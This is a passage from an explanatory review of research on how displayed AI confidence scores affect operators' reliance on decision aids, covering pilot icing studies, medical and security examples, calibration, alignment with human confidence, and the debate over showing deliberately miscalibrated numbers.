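| Declines the same alerts, but understates its confidence | 62 | 50% | 5% | 47 points |

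The system that always gives an answer guesses when it doesn't know, and its stated confidence of 60% is perfectly calibrated. The last system almost never guesses, but an analyst who believed its stated confidence of 50% would waste time checking advice that is nearly always right.

Software that rarely guesses on factual questions may still guess when recommending actions, where it may have to return an empty list instead of saying it doesn't know a fact. A security team could measure this on its own alerts by including some for which the records don't support any recommendation and counting how often the software makes one anyway.

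## How operators respond to a displayed confidence

Operators can rely on recommendations too much or too little. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, such as isolating a laptop when the suspected intruder is a colleague fixing it. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice, such as leaving a compromised laptop connected because the last few alerts were false. A displayed confidence helps if it reduces both errors, or reduces one by more than it increases the other.

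### Why average trust is a poor measure

Researchers and vendors often ask operators how much they trust a system, or count how often operators follow it. Neither figure shows whether operators can tell good advice from bad. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and four analysts respond differently:

| Analyst | Bad advice followed | Good advice rejected | Total errors |
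|---|---|---|---|
| Follows exactly the 80 that are right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows 80 at random | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Follows all 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Follows 60 at random | 12 | 32 | 44 |

The first two analysts follow the software equally often, but one makes no errors and the other makes 32. If a new display led the second analyst to follow every recommendation, their errors would fall to 20, but only because the software is usually right. They would be no better at spotting bad advice and would act on more of it. A display that made the same analyst more cautious would increase their total errors, though they would act on less bad advice.

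People can accept a system's errors and overrule its correct decisions in the same task. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave people a simulated facial recognition system to help them match pairs of faces. The system improved their accuracy, but they consistently did worse than the system alone. Even when it erred only on pairs that people find easy (those with human accuracy above 89%), participants often failed to correct it, and they also overruled many of its correct decisions.

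### Pilots and an icing aid

Some of the best evidence from trained operators comes from a study of how pilots handle ice on aircraft. Pilots mostly check for ice by looking, but they can't always see the tail, and ice there calls for a different response from ice on the wings. Nadine Sarter's research group tested an aid on 27 commercial pilots, who each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid. Nine had a *status display*, which showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display*, which recommended a response. The information on the displays was right 70% of the time.

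Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. In one set of results, the stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. At those rates, an aid that is right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of encounters, which is worse than having no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without an aid.

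Wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information. The harm was also greater in unfamiliar icing conditions, where pilots would most want advice. The researchers concluded that status displays are safer when mistakes have serious consequences or there is time to think, while commands may be better in an emergency such as a stall, when any delay is dangerous.

A ranked list of actions is a command display. A status display for the laptop might instead show "unusual logins from this laptop since 09:40". The analyst would then have to work out the response, which takes longer but gives them a better chance of noticing that something doesn't fit.

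McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would make better use of a decision aid for in-flight icing if it displayed its confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated confidence in its current performance. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working.

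The reversals suggest that the display helped partly by making pilots doubt wrong advice early enough to recover after following it. An analyst can similarly reconnect a laptop, but many other decisions, such as firing a weapon, leave no time to reconsider. The experiment compared two kinds of information about reliability, so it doesn't show how the pilots would have done without any.

### Telling people how reliable an aid is

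Soldiers have a similar problem with combat identification aids, which are meant to keep them from shooting their own side. A device on the rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If there is no answer, the target could be an enemy or a friend whose transponder is broken.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, had 24 people use a simulated aid at different levels of reliability, and told half of them how reliable it was. That half adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, showed the aid's reliability on the display. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with the target's identity than when it showed the two separately.

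People also adjust to an aid's errors when nobody tells them how often it is wrong. In an underwater mine detection task, Knocton found that the number of false alarms from the aid affected how readily participants who had not been told its error rate reported a mine.

But people can adjust to a displayed confidence and still use it badly. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss asked 41 undergraduates to look for an enemy target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. An aid then gave a calibrated confidence of 75%, 50% or 25% that a target was present, or gave no advice.

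The students' answers followed the displayed confidence scores, which Spain and Bliss took as a sign of well-calibrated reliance. The published averages suggest a less favourable interpretation. When the images were poor, students reported a target in about 80% of the images marked 75% and about 40% of those marked 25%, and in both cases it made little difference whether a target was there.

They were right about 64% of the time at 75% confidence and 53% at 25%, but would have been right 75% of the time at both levels if they had always chosen the likelier answer. They seem to have chosen each answer roughly as often as it was likely to be right. An analyst who did this with a calibrated confidence score of 92% would reject about one recommendation in twelve, and most of the rejected recommendations would be right.

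The higher number also led to more false alarms. For poor images without a target, students wrongly reported one 57% of the time with no aid and 81% of the time when the aid showed 75%. Some increase is reasonable, because a target was more likely in images where the aid showed 75%, but a correct number can still make one kind of error more common.

The students also gave the same number more weight when the aid had a better reputation. Spain and Bliss told some of them that the aid was highly advanced and the others that it was obsolete. When it showed 50% for poor images, students who were told it was advanced reported a target 66% of the time, compared with 53% for the others. A vendor's reputation might similarly affect how analysts read a 92%.

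### Medical experts who agreed with wrong predictions

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's predicted cell type and an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses (40%).

Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone aren't enough to prevent over-reliance. That is plausible, but three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, indicating high confidence. An expert who followed one of those predictions was using the display as intended, and the fault lay in the score. The experiment also had no group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores made the experts more or less likely to agree with mistakes. Five people are also too few to put much weight on the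 40%.

The experts then saw an explanation of which parts of the image made the model uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones that had a high uncertainty score. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with a low score. In four responses, an expert became more confident in such a prediction because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. The experts seem to have taken agreement about what was difficult as evidence that the prediction was right.

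### How AI confidence changes people's own confidence

Operators decide whether to follow advice partly by how sure they are of their own judgment, and a displayed confidence can change how sure they are. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 US crowd workers to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and gave an average confidence of 80.4%. The workers were right 64% of the time on their own.

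While people worked with an AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence, and it stayed closer afterwards. Telling people after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect. The effect did not clearly differ between people who were advised by the AI, shared the decision with it, or watched it decide.

While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence level made their calibration worse. For example, if someone is right 64% of the time and working with the AI raises their confidence from 72% to 76%, the gap grows from 8 points to 12. Before working with the AI, the more confident participants were slightly more accurate than the others (a correlation of 0.17). During and after the collaboration, there was no clear relationship between confidence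 and accuracy.

When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its correct predictions, followed fewer of its wrong ones, and were less accurate overall. Li and colleagues explain that most of these people had become too sure of themselves, so they stuck to their own answers. These correlations don't prove that the AI's confidence caused the rejections, but they suggest that displaying a high confidence could lead people to rely on the AI too little as well as too much.

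The experiment had no group that worked alone throughout, so some of the change could have come from practice. Li and colleagues point out that some people's confidence started above the AI's and fell, while others' started below it and rose. This is evidence against a general rise in confidence, but people with unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average the next time anyway. The task was also easy to learn and had low stakes, unlike most operational decisions.

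If the effect also occurs among professionals, it would weaken the common safeguard of asking operators for their own judgment before they see the software's. Li and colleagues' participants gave their own judgment first on every question, and their confidence still shifted. Regular feedback on operators' own accuracy seems more promising, and a security team could provide it once it knows each outcome.

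### Percentages, frequencies, words and colours

Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, compared two formats on a ranked list much like a helpdesk panel. They asked 104 people, about half of them students, to answer ten customer emails by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked. One group saw a decimal number beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. For two of the emails, the right reply was in second place:

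| Scores of the first two replies | Traffic lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

Numbers worked better for the first email and lights for the second. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply to the first email, while two yellow lights prompted them to choose for themselves in the second. This fits the known tendency of colours and bands to exaggerate some differences and hide others.

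It doesn't explain why people with numbers did so much better on the first email, where the AI's preference for the wrong reply was stronger. The emails probably differed in difficulty. Over both emails, people chose correctly 81% of the time with numbers and 86% with lights, which is too small a difference to show which display worked better. The groups also differed on an email where the AI had ranked the right reply first, with 96% choosing correctly with numbers and 80% with lights. Markus and colleagues couldn't explain that difference.

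Colours have no fixed meaning either. Markus and colleagues used red for a low score, while Spain and Bliss used it for the highest confidence. Spain and Bliss also put the number and the colour on the same bar, so we can't tell from their results which of the two affected people.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a shaded forecast range with 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses. The prototype predicted how much care a ward would need and how many staff would be absent. A line showed the most likely value, and in some versions shading around it showed a 95% range.

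The staff easily found the days on which the shift plan needed a change, scoring at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 means they named all the right days and no others. They scored 0.31 when asked for the days with the most uncertainty and 0.38 for the days with the least. Many looked for where the shading was highest or lowest instead of where it was widest or narrowest, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.0 out of 7 without the shading and 3.9 with it, though their answers to the other questions were not clearly better or worse.

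Some of them also didn't see what to do with the information. One asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. A display that paired the uncertainty with this kind of advice might have been more useful than the shading alone.

The prototype also suggested changes to the shift plan, with or without a short reason for each. The staff accepted about 4.5 of six suggestions either way. When the screen showed reasons, the staff spent a smaller share of their viewing time on the shift plan (a median of 64%, compared with 71% without them). They may therefore have relied on the reasons in place of some of their own checking.

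The evidence on natural frequencies, such as "works in 9 of 10 cases like this", is disputed. Cao and colleagues (2024) tested them on a skin cancer screening task and, according to Rollwagen and colleagues, found that they helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately and made them less prone to confirmation bias. Markus and colleagues cite the same work but say that the evidence for frequencies over probabilities remains inconclusive.

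There is even less evidence on verbal labels. Neither the rain forecast study in Oregon nor the interviews about ARGUS's labels measured whether words help people tell good advice from bad.

### Why the experiments disagree

Displayed confidence helped the instructor pilots, but it made the hospital staff less sure of their decisions without clearly improving them. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. McGuirl and Sarter counted stalls, so they could tell whether the display led to better flying. A fall in confidence is harder to judge, because it is an improvement if the forecasts are unreliable but does harm if it makes a ward manager ignore a good forecast.

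The operators also had different opportunities to check the advice. A pilot finds out within seconds whether the aircraft is responding, and low confidence is a reason to try something else. A ward manager plans shifts four to ten weeks ahead and gets no such immediate feedback. The medical experts had only a still image and the model's prediction, so a low uncertainty score on a wrong prediction gave them no reason to look again.

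An analyst with the laptop will probably find the 92% most useful when they can check it against something else, such as a phone call to the employee or new activity in the logs. The team can therefore also make a low number useful by displaying the next check beside it.

### First place on the list

An operator may also choose the first action in a ranked list just because it comes first. In web search, people tend to click the top result even when an experimenter has moved a less relevant one there. A hurried analyst may do the same, especially if the top action is usually right.

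The experiment by Markus and colleagues suggests that this effect has limits. When the AI's first choice was right, people chose the right reply 94% of the time. When it was wrong, they still did so 84% of the time, so they usually passed over the top option. But they could read the email and judge the replies for themselves, and the number or light beside the first reply warned them to be careful. Markus and colleagues didn't vary the order while keeping the scores the same, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the score.

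A confidence score can influence people regardless of its position in a list. In a facial recognition experiment, participants compared a photograph of a perpetrator with three candidates, none of whom was the right person. The researchers assigned the candidates' confidence scores at random, and participants rated the candidate with the high score as looking most like the perpetrator. In a ranked list of actions, the highest-scoring action normally comes first, so the effects of score and position would add to each other.

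The length of the list also affects performance. *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* tested inexperienced and experienced reviewers on lists of candidate faces. With 100 faces on the list, both groups made more false identifications, found fewer true matches, took longer and were less confident. Reviewers who answered correctly usually did so quickly, while those whose search failed tended to guess. An action list of three or four options is far shorter, but the Air Force's battle management tools produced much longer ones.

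A security team that already randomises the order of near-tied actions to compare their success rates could also measure how position affects its analysts, as long as each confidence score stays beside its own action. If analysts isolate the laptop more often when isolation is listed first, position must be influencing them, because the lists differ only in order.

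## Whether a calibrated number is the best one to show

Most of the methods described so far try to produce a calibrated number, on the assumption that an operator who sees it will decide better. That assumption has three premises:

- The number is calibrated, so it is true on average.
- The operator reads the number as meant, and doesn't act on 92% as if it were 80%.
- The operator combines the number sensibly with private knowledge, meaning anything they know that isn't in the software's data.

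A team with enough recorded outcomes can make the confidence score roughly accurate on average, at least for actions it takes often. But recalibration doesn't determine how operators interpret or use the score.

### Combining the number with private knowledge

Suppose the software displays the chance that an intruder is on a laptop, and an analyst decides whether to isolate the laptop or keep watching. Suppose also that a needless isolation and a missed intruder are equally bad. The table uses invented data to show how many of 600 alerts were real intrusions.

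| Displayed chance | Analyst suspicious | Analyst not suspicious | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| 40% | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Either | 130 of 200 (65%) | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 200 of 600 |

Suppose the displayed confidence score is perfectly calibrated and the analyst's suspicion is also informative, but the two sometimes rest on the same evidence. The software shows 40% after an odd remote login, and an analyst who is suspicious at that point has usually noticed the same login, so the suspicion adds nothing. When the software shows 30%, a suspicious analyst usually knows something that isn't in the logs, for example that a stranger phoned the employee to ask for a password.

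The best rule, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 laptops, is to isolate only when the analyst is suspicious and the screen shows 30%. Hardly anyone would find this rule, because a suspicious analyst would have to isolate at the lower number but not at the higher one. An analyst who never becomes less willing to isolate as the number rises can get at most 460 right, by isolating whenever they are suspicious, whatever the screen shows.

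*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that there are infinitely many situations in which every rational operator does worse than the best decision rule, even though the displayed confidence is perfectly calibrated and the operator's own confidence is higher for likelier events. Operators count as rational if, having chosen to act at some level of their own confidence and the displayed one, they would also act at higher levels. This can happen even if the software displays the exact probability given all of its data. The theorem doesn't show how common such situations are, and it covers only yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no events.

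Combining the two probabilities with a formula can also produce worse decisions than using either one alone. On the laptops, suppose the team averages the analyst's probability (65% or 17.5%) with the displayed one and isolates when the average is above 50%. It then makes 380 right decisions, while the analyst alone would make 460 and the software alone would make 400 by never isolating. Following whichever probability is further from 50% also gives 380.

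*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two sources, unless it practically always follows the same source. The rule can safely switch to the other source only when that source is completely certain. A calibrated 95% isn't enough, because the true rate may be far from 95% in the cases where the two sources disagree. To do better, the team needs records of the analyst's judgment, the displayed number and the outcome for the same cases.

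### Alignment with the operator's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose an extra requirement called *alignment*. Write h for the operator's confidence before seeing the screen and b for the displayed confidence. The two are perfectly aligned if

P(Y = 1, given h and b) ≤ P(Y = 1, given h′ and b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Under this condition, the event never becomes less likely when either confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. The laptop display violates it by 50 percentage points. When the analyst is suspicious, the chance of an intruder is 90% if the display shows the lower number but 40% if it shows the higher one.

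A rational operator can follow the best rule if alignment is perfect. Otherwise, if a right decision is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, the best rational rule loses at most 2.5 times the largest violation of alignment. A violation of 4 percentage points therefore means a loss of at most 0.1 points per decision. This limit can be very loose. For the laptops it is more than one point per decision, while the actual loss is 20 decisions in 600, or about 0.03 points per decision.

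Multicalibration over the operator's levels of confidence guarantees alignment. On the laptop screen, the 30% would become 90% for suspicious analysts and 10% for other analysts, and the 40% would stay the same. An analyst who isolates when the number shown is above 50% would then make all 480 right decisions.

This requires the analyst to state a view before seeing the number, and the team to have enough outcomes at each level of confidence. The new number already includes the analyst's suspicion, so an analyst who adjusts it upwards for being suspicious counts the same evidence twice. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence drifts towards that of an AI they work with, so the team would probably have to refit the correction from time to time.

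### A card game with a calibrated AI

The 2023 paper had only indirect evidence that alignment helps people. In existing data on four tasks, people advised by an AI did better than the AI alone on only one, recognising US cities. The AI's confidence was best aligned with people's own on that task, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card would be red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design, because each confidence value was the average of the shares of red cards in two piles, one above that value and one below it.

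The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample. A second group saw a sample tilted towards the AI's number. If the AI showed 60% and the pile was 70% red, black cards were more likely to appear, which made red look less common than it was. A third group saw a sample tilted away from the AI's number. The fourth group saw the same cards as the group with the worst alignment, but was shown a multicalibrated number, fitted on data from 302 of the participants.

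| Cards shown | Largest alignment violation | ECE of the AI's number |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Tilted away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Tilted towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Tilted towards it, number multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The ECE figures come from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's 2025 preprint of the study. The first three groups had the same AI, so their differences in ECE are probably due to chance. But a buyer who looked only at ECE would have preferred the worst-aligned of the three.

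A guess counted as right if it was the better bet given the whole pile, whatever card came up. When a participant's first guess was wrong, the final guess was right at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned one. When the first guess was right, the final guess was right slightly less often in the well-aligned groups, by 1 and 2 points.

The 15-point gap is weaker evidence for changing a display than it looks, because the groups differed in the cards they saw, not in the AI's numbers. The theorem doesn't explain the gap, since a rational player could have done almost equally well in every group. A more likely explanation is that the AI disagreed with people more often in the well-aligned groups, which gave them more chances to correct a wrong first guess but also to abandon a right one.

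Only the multicalibrated group tests a change in the number itself. Its gain was about 2 points, whether the first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for a gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong, with odds of about 2.6 to 1 that there was any improvement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a finer correction or more calibration data to have a larger effect, which is possible, but they haven't shown it.

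### Learning when to trust the number

Alignment might matter more over months of use, because it makes the best rule easier to learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) measure this with *regret*, the total payoff a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Suppose the operator has H levels of confidence, the screen can show B different numbers and the learner makes T decisions. Without alignment, there are always situations in which regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps regret to about √(H × T × log T), regardless of B.

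This is because alignment leaves less to learn. The card game has four levels of confidence and 13 displayed numbers, so without alignment a learner has to work out what to do for each of 52 combinations. With alignment, each level of confidence has a single cut-off in the displayed number above which it is best to act, so the learner has to work out only four cut-offs.

The method was tested on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, none of which was perfectly aligned. A learner that assumed alignment did better than one that didn't in every case except predicting people's incomes, where the chance of a high income didn't rise steadily with the displayed number. These learners were algorithms, so people may not learn as efficiently. The theory also assumes that the learner sees the right answer whatever they decide, but people often don't find out whether an alert they dismissed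 was correct.

### Reading the number as meant

Even an operator with no private knowledge can give a percentage too much or too little weight. According to prospect theory, a well-known account of how people make risky choices, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the perceived probability is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

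where γ comes from experiments. With γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, 10% feels like 17% and 92% feels like 81%.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a display should compensate for this. In one experiment, 150 people saw chances of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

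Recalibration hardly changed what people did. The correlation between their ratings and the predictions rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. Nizri and colleagues then applied the perception formula in reverse, so that a true chance of 81% would be displayed as roughly 92%. This gave the highest correlation in both experiments, although for loans it wasn't clearly higher than with the same correction applied to the uncalibrated numbers. People's stated trust was about the same with every version except one with random outcomes.

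A higher correlation may not mean better decisions. Suppose someone should cancel a picnic whenever the chance of rain is above 40%. With a calibrated forecast, their best answers are "not at all" below 40% and "very much" above it. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this gives a correlation of about 0.85. Someone who raises their answer in proportion to the forecast could get close to 1 but would never commit to a clear plan. The bonuses the loan officers earned for good decisions would have been a better test, but Nizri and colleagues compare the versions only on correlation and trust.

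### The case for deliberate miscalibration

The corrected display was no longer calibrated. If operators misread calibrated scores in a predictable way, a designer might get better decisions by showing scores that are deliberately miscalibrated to offset the error.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) makes the best-known case for showing an uncalibrated number. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcasm and incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers. About half the time, they didn't change their answer. The researchers trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, and used it to find the distortion of the AI's confidence that should lead to the most accurate final answers. This distortion made the AI seem more confident without changing which answer it recommended.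 At one setting of their formula, no advice would appear with less than 73% confidence.

In tests with new participants, the inflated confidence improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among people in the UK, the same distortion raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities, compared with showing the original confidence.

The likely reason is that the advice was right 78–90% of the time, while participants on their own were right 64–73% of the time, so nearly anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Inflated confidence could harm an operator who knows more than the software, and it also makes wrong advice more persuasive. The "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers, though this probably matters little for the result.

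*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) found a benefit from the opposite distortion, underconfidence. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first practised with the right answers, then with predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally worked alone. A third saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another third saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly below 10% or above 90%, and the rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

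Only the people who had seen the cautious numbers became better calibrated. Their average calibration error, in Murphy's squared form, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. The people who had seen the cautious numbers did not become clearly better than the others at telling the cells apart. Accuracy was about 70% at first and rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in every group.

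The novices seem to have copied the AI's general level of certainty. Certainty that suits a model with 94% accuracy is too high for someone who is right 70% of the time. The novices didn't learn *which* cells to be unsure about, so telling them to be less certain might have worked as well, but the experiment had no group to test this.

The two studies support opposite conclusions because they measured different things. Vodrahalli and colleagues wanted better answers while the advice was on screen, and Hegeman and colleagues wanted better judgment after the AI was gone. An operator's display affects both. Showing exaggerated confidence might help an analyst with today's alerts but leave them overconfident when the software is down.

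Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public answering yes-or-no questions. The pilots in the icing study were trained operators, but that study didn't compare calibrated numbers with deliberately distorted ones. Choosing among several actions is also harder to study. To align the scores on a list of three actions, the software would need the analyst's own confidence in each one. With four confidence levels per action, there are 64 combinations to collect outcomes for, and each case shows the outcome of only one action.

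### Objections to a deliberately wrong number

The most obvious objection to showing an altered number is that it misleads the person who has to answer for the decision. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead its users, and say their methods aren't currently suitable for practical use. Hegeman and colleagues reject covert misreporting and want the calibrated probability to stay available, with any altered version labelled as such. It's an open question whether an altered number still works once people know it has been altered.

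A number corrected for perceived probability can mislead when it is reused, even if the correction is arguably honest because it is meant to leave the operator with a true impression. People copy numbers into reports, quote them to managers and use them in automatic rules. A rule that isolates any laptop above 90% would act on an inflated 92% when the real chance was 81%.

Deliberately distorting the displayed number also makes the software harder to audit. If isolation works in 81 of 100 cases marked 92%, a reviewer can't tell from records of the screen whether the software is faulty or the designer added 11 points on purpose. A vendor could then excuse any overconfidence as deliberate. The team can avoid this by logging the calibrated number, the displayed number and the rule for converting one to the other.

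Analysts may also learn to discount an inflated number. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's responses stay the same over time, and their participants never learned whether individual answers were right. Nizri and colleagues showed participants the outcomes, and when these were random, participants' ratings followed the predictions less closely, even over just 20 cases. A gap of 11 points is much harder to notice than random outcomes, but an analyst who kept count would probably see it after a few dozen cases. If analysts then marked every number down, the designer would have to inflate the numbers further to get the same effect, and analysts would have good reason to distrust the calibrated numbers too.

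Analysts who share a screen may need different numbers. Cautious numbers might help a new analyst who is too sure of everything, while bold ones might help a colleague who ignores good advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that the ideal distortion depends on the individual, and that finding it would require an accurate model of how that person uses advice. If each analyst had their own version, two of them could see 75% and 95% for the same laptop and argue about a difference that the software had created. A calibrated number gives them a common starting point, and the team can train each analyst separately in how to use it.
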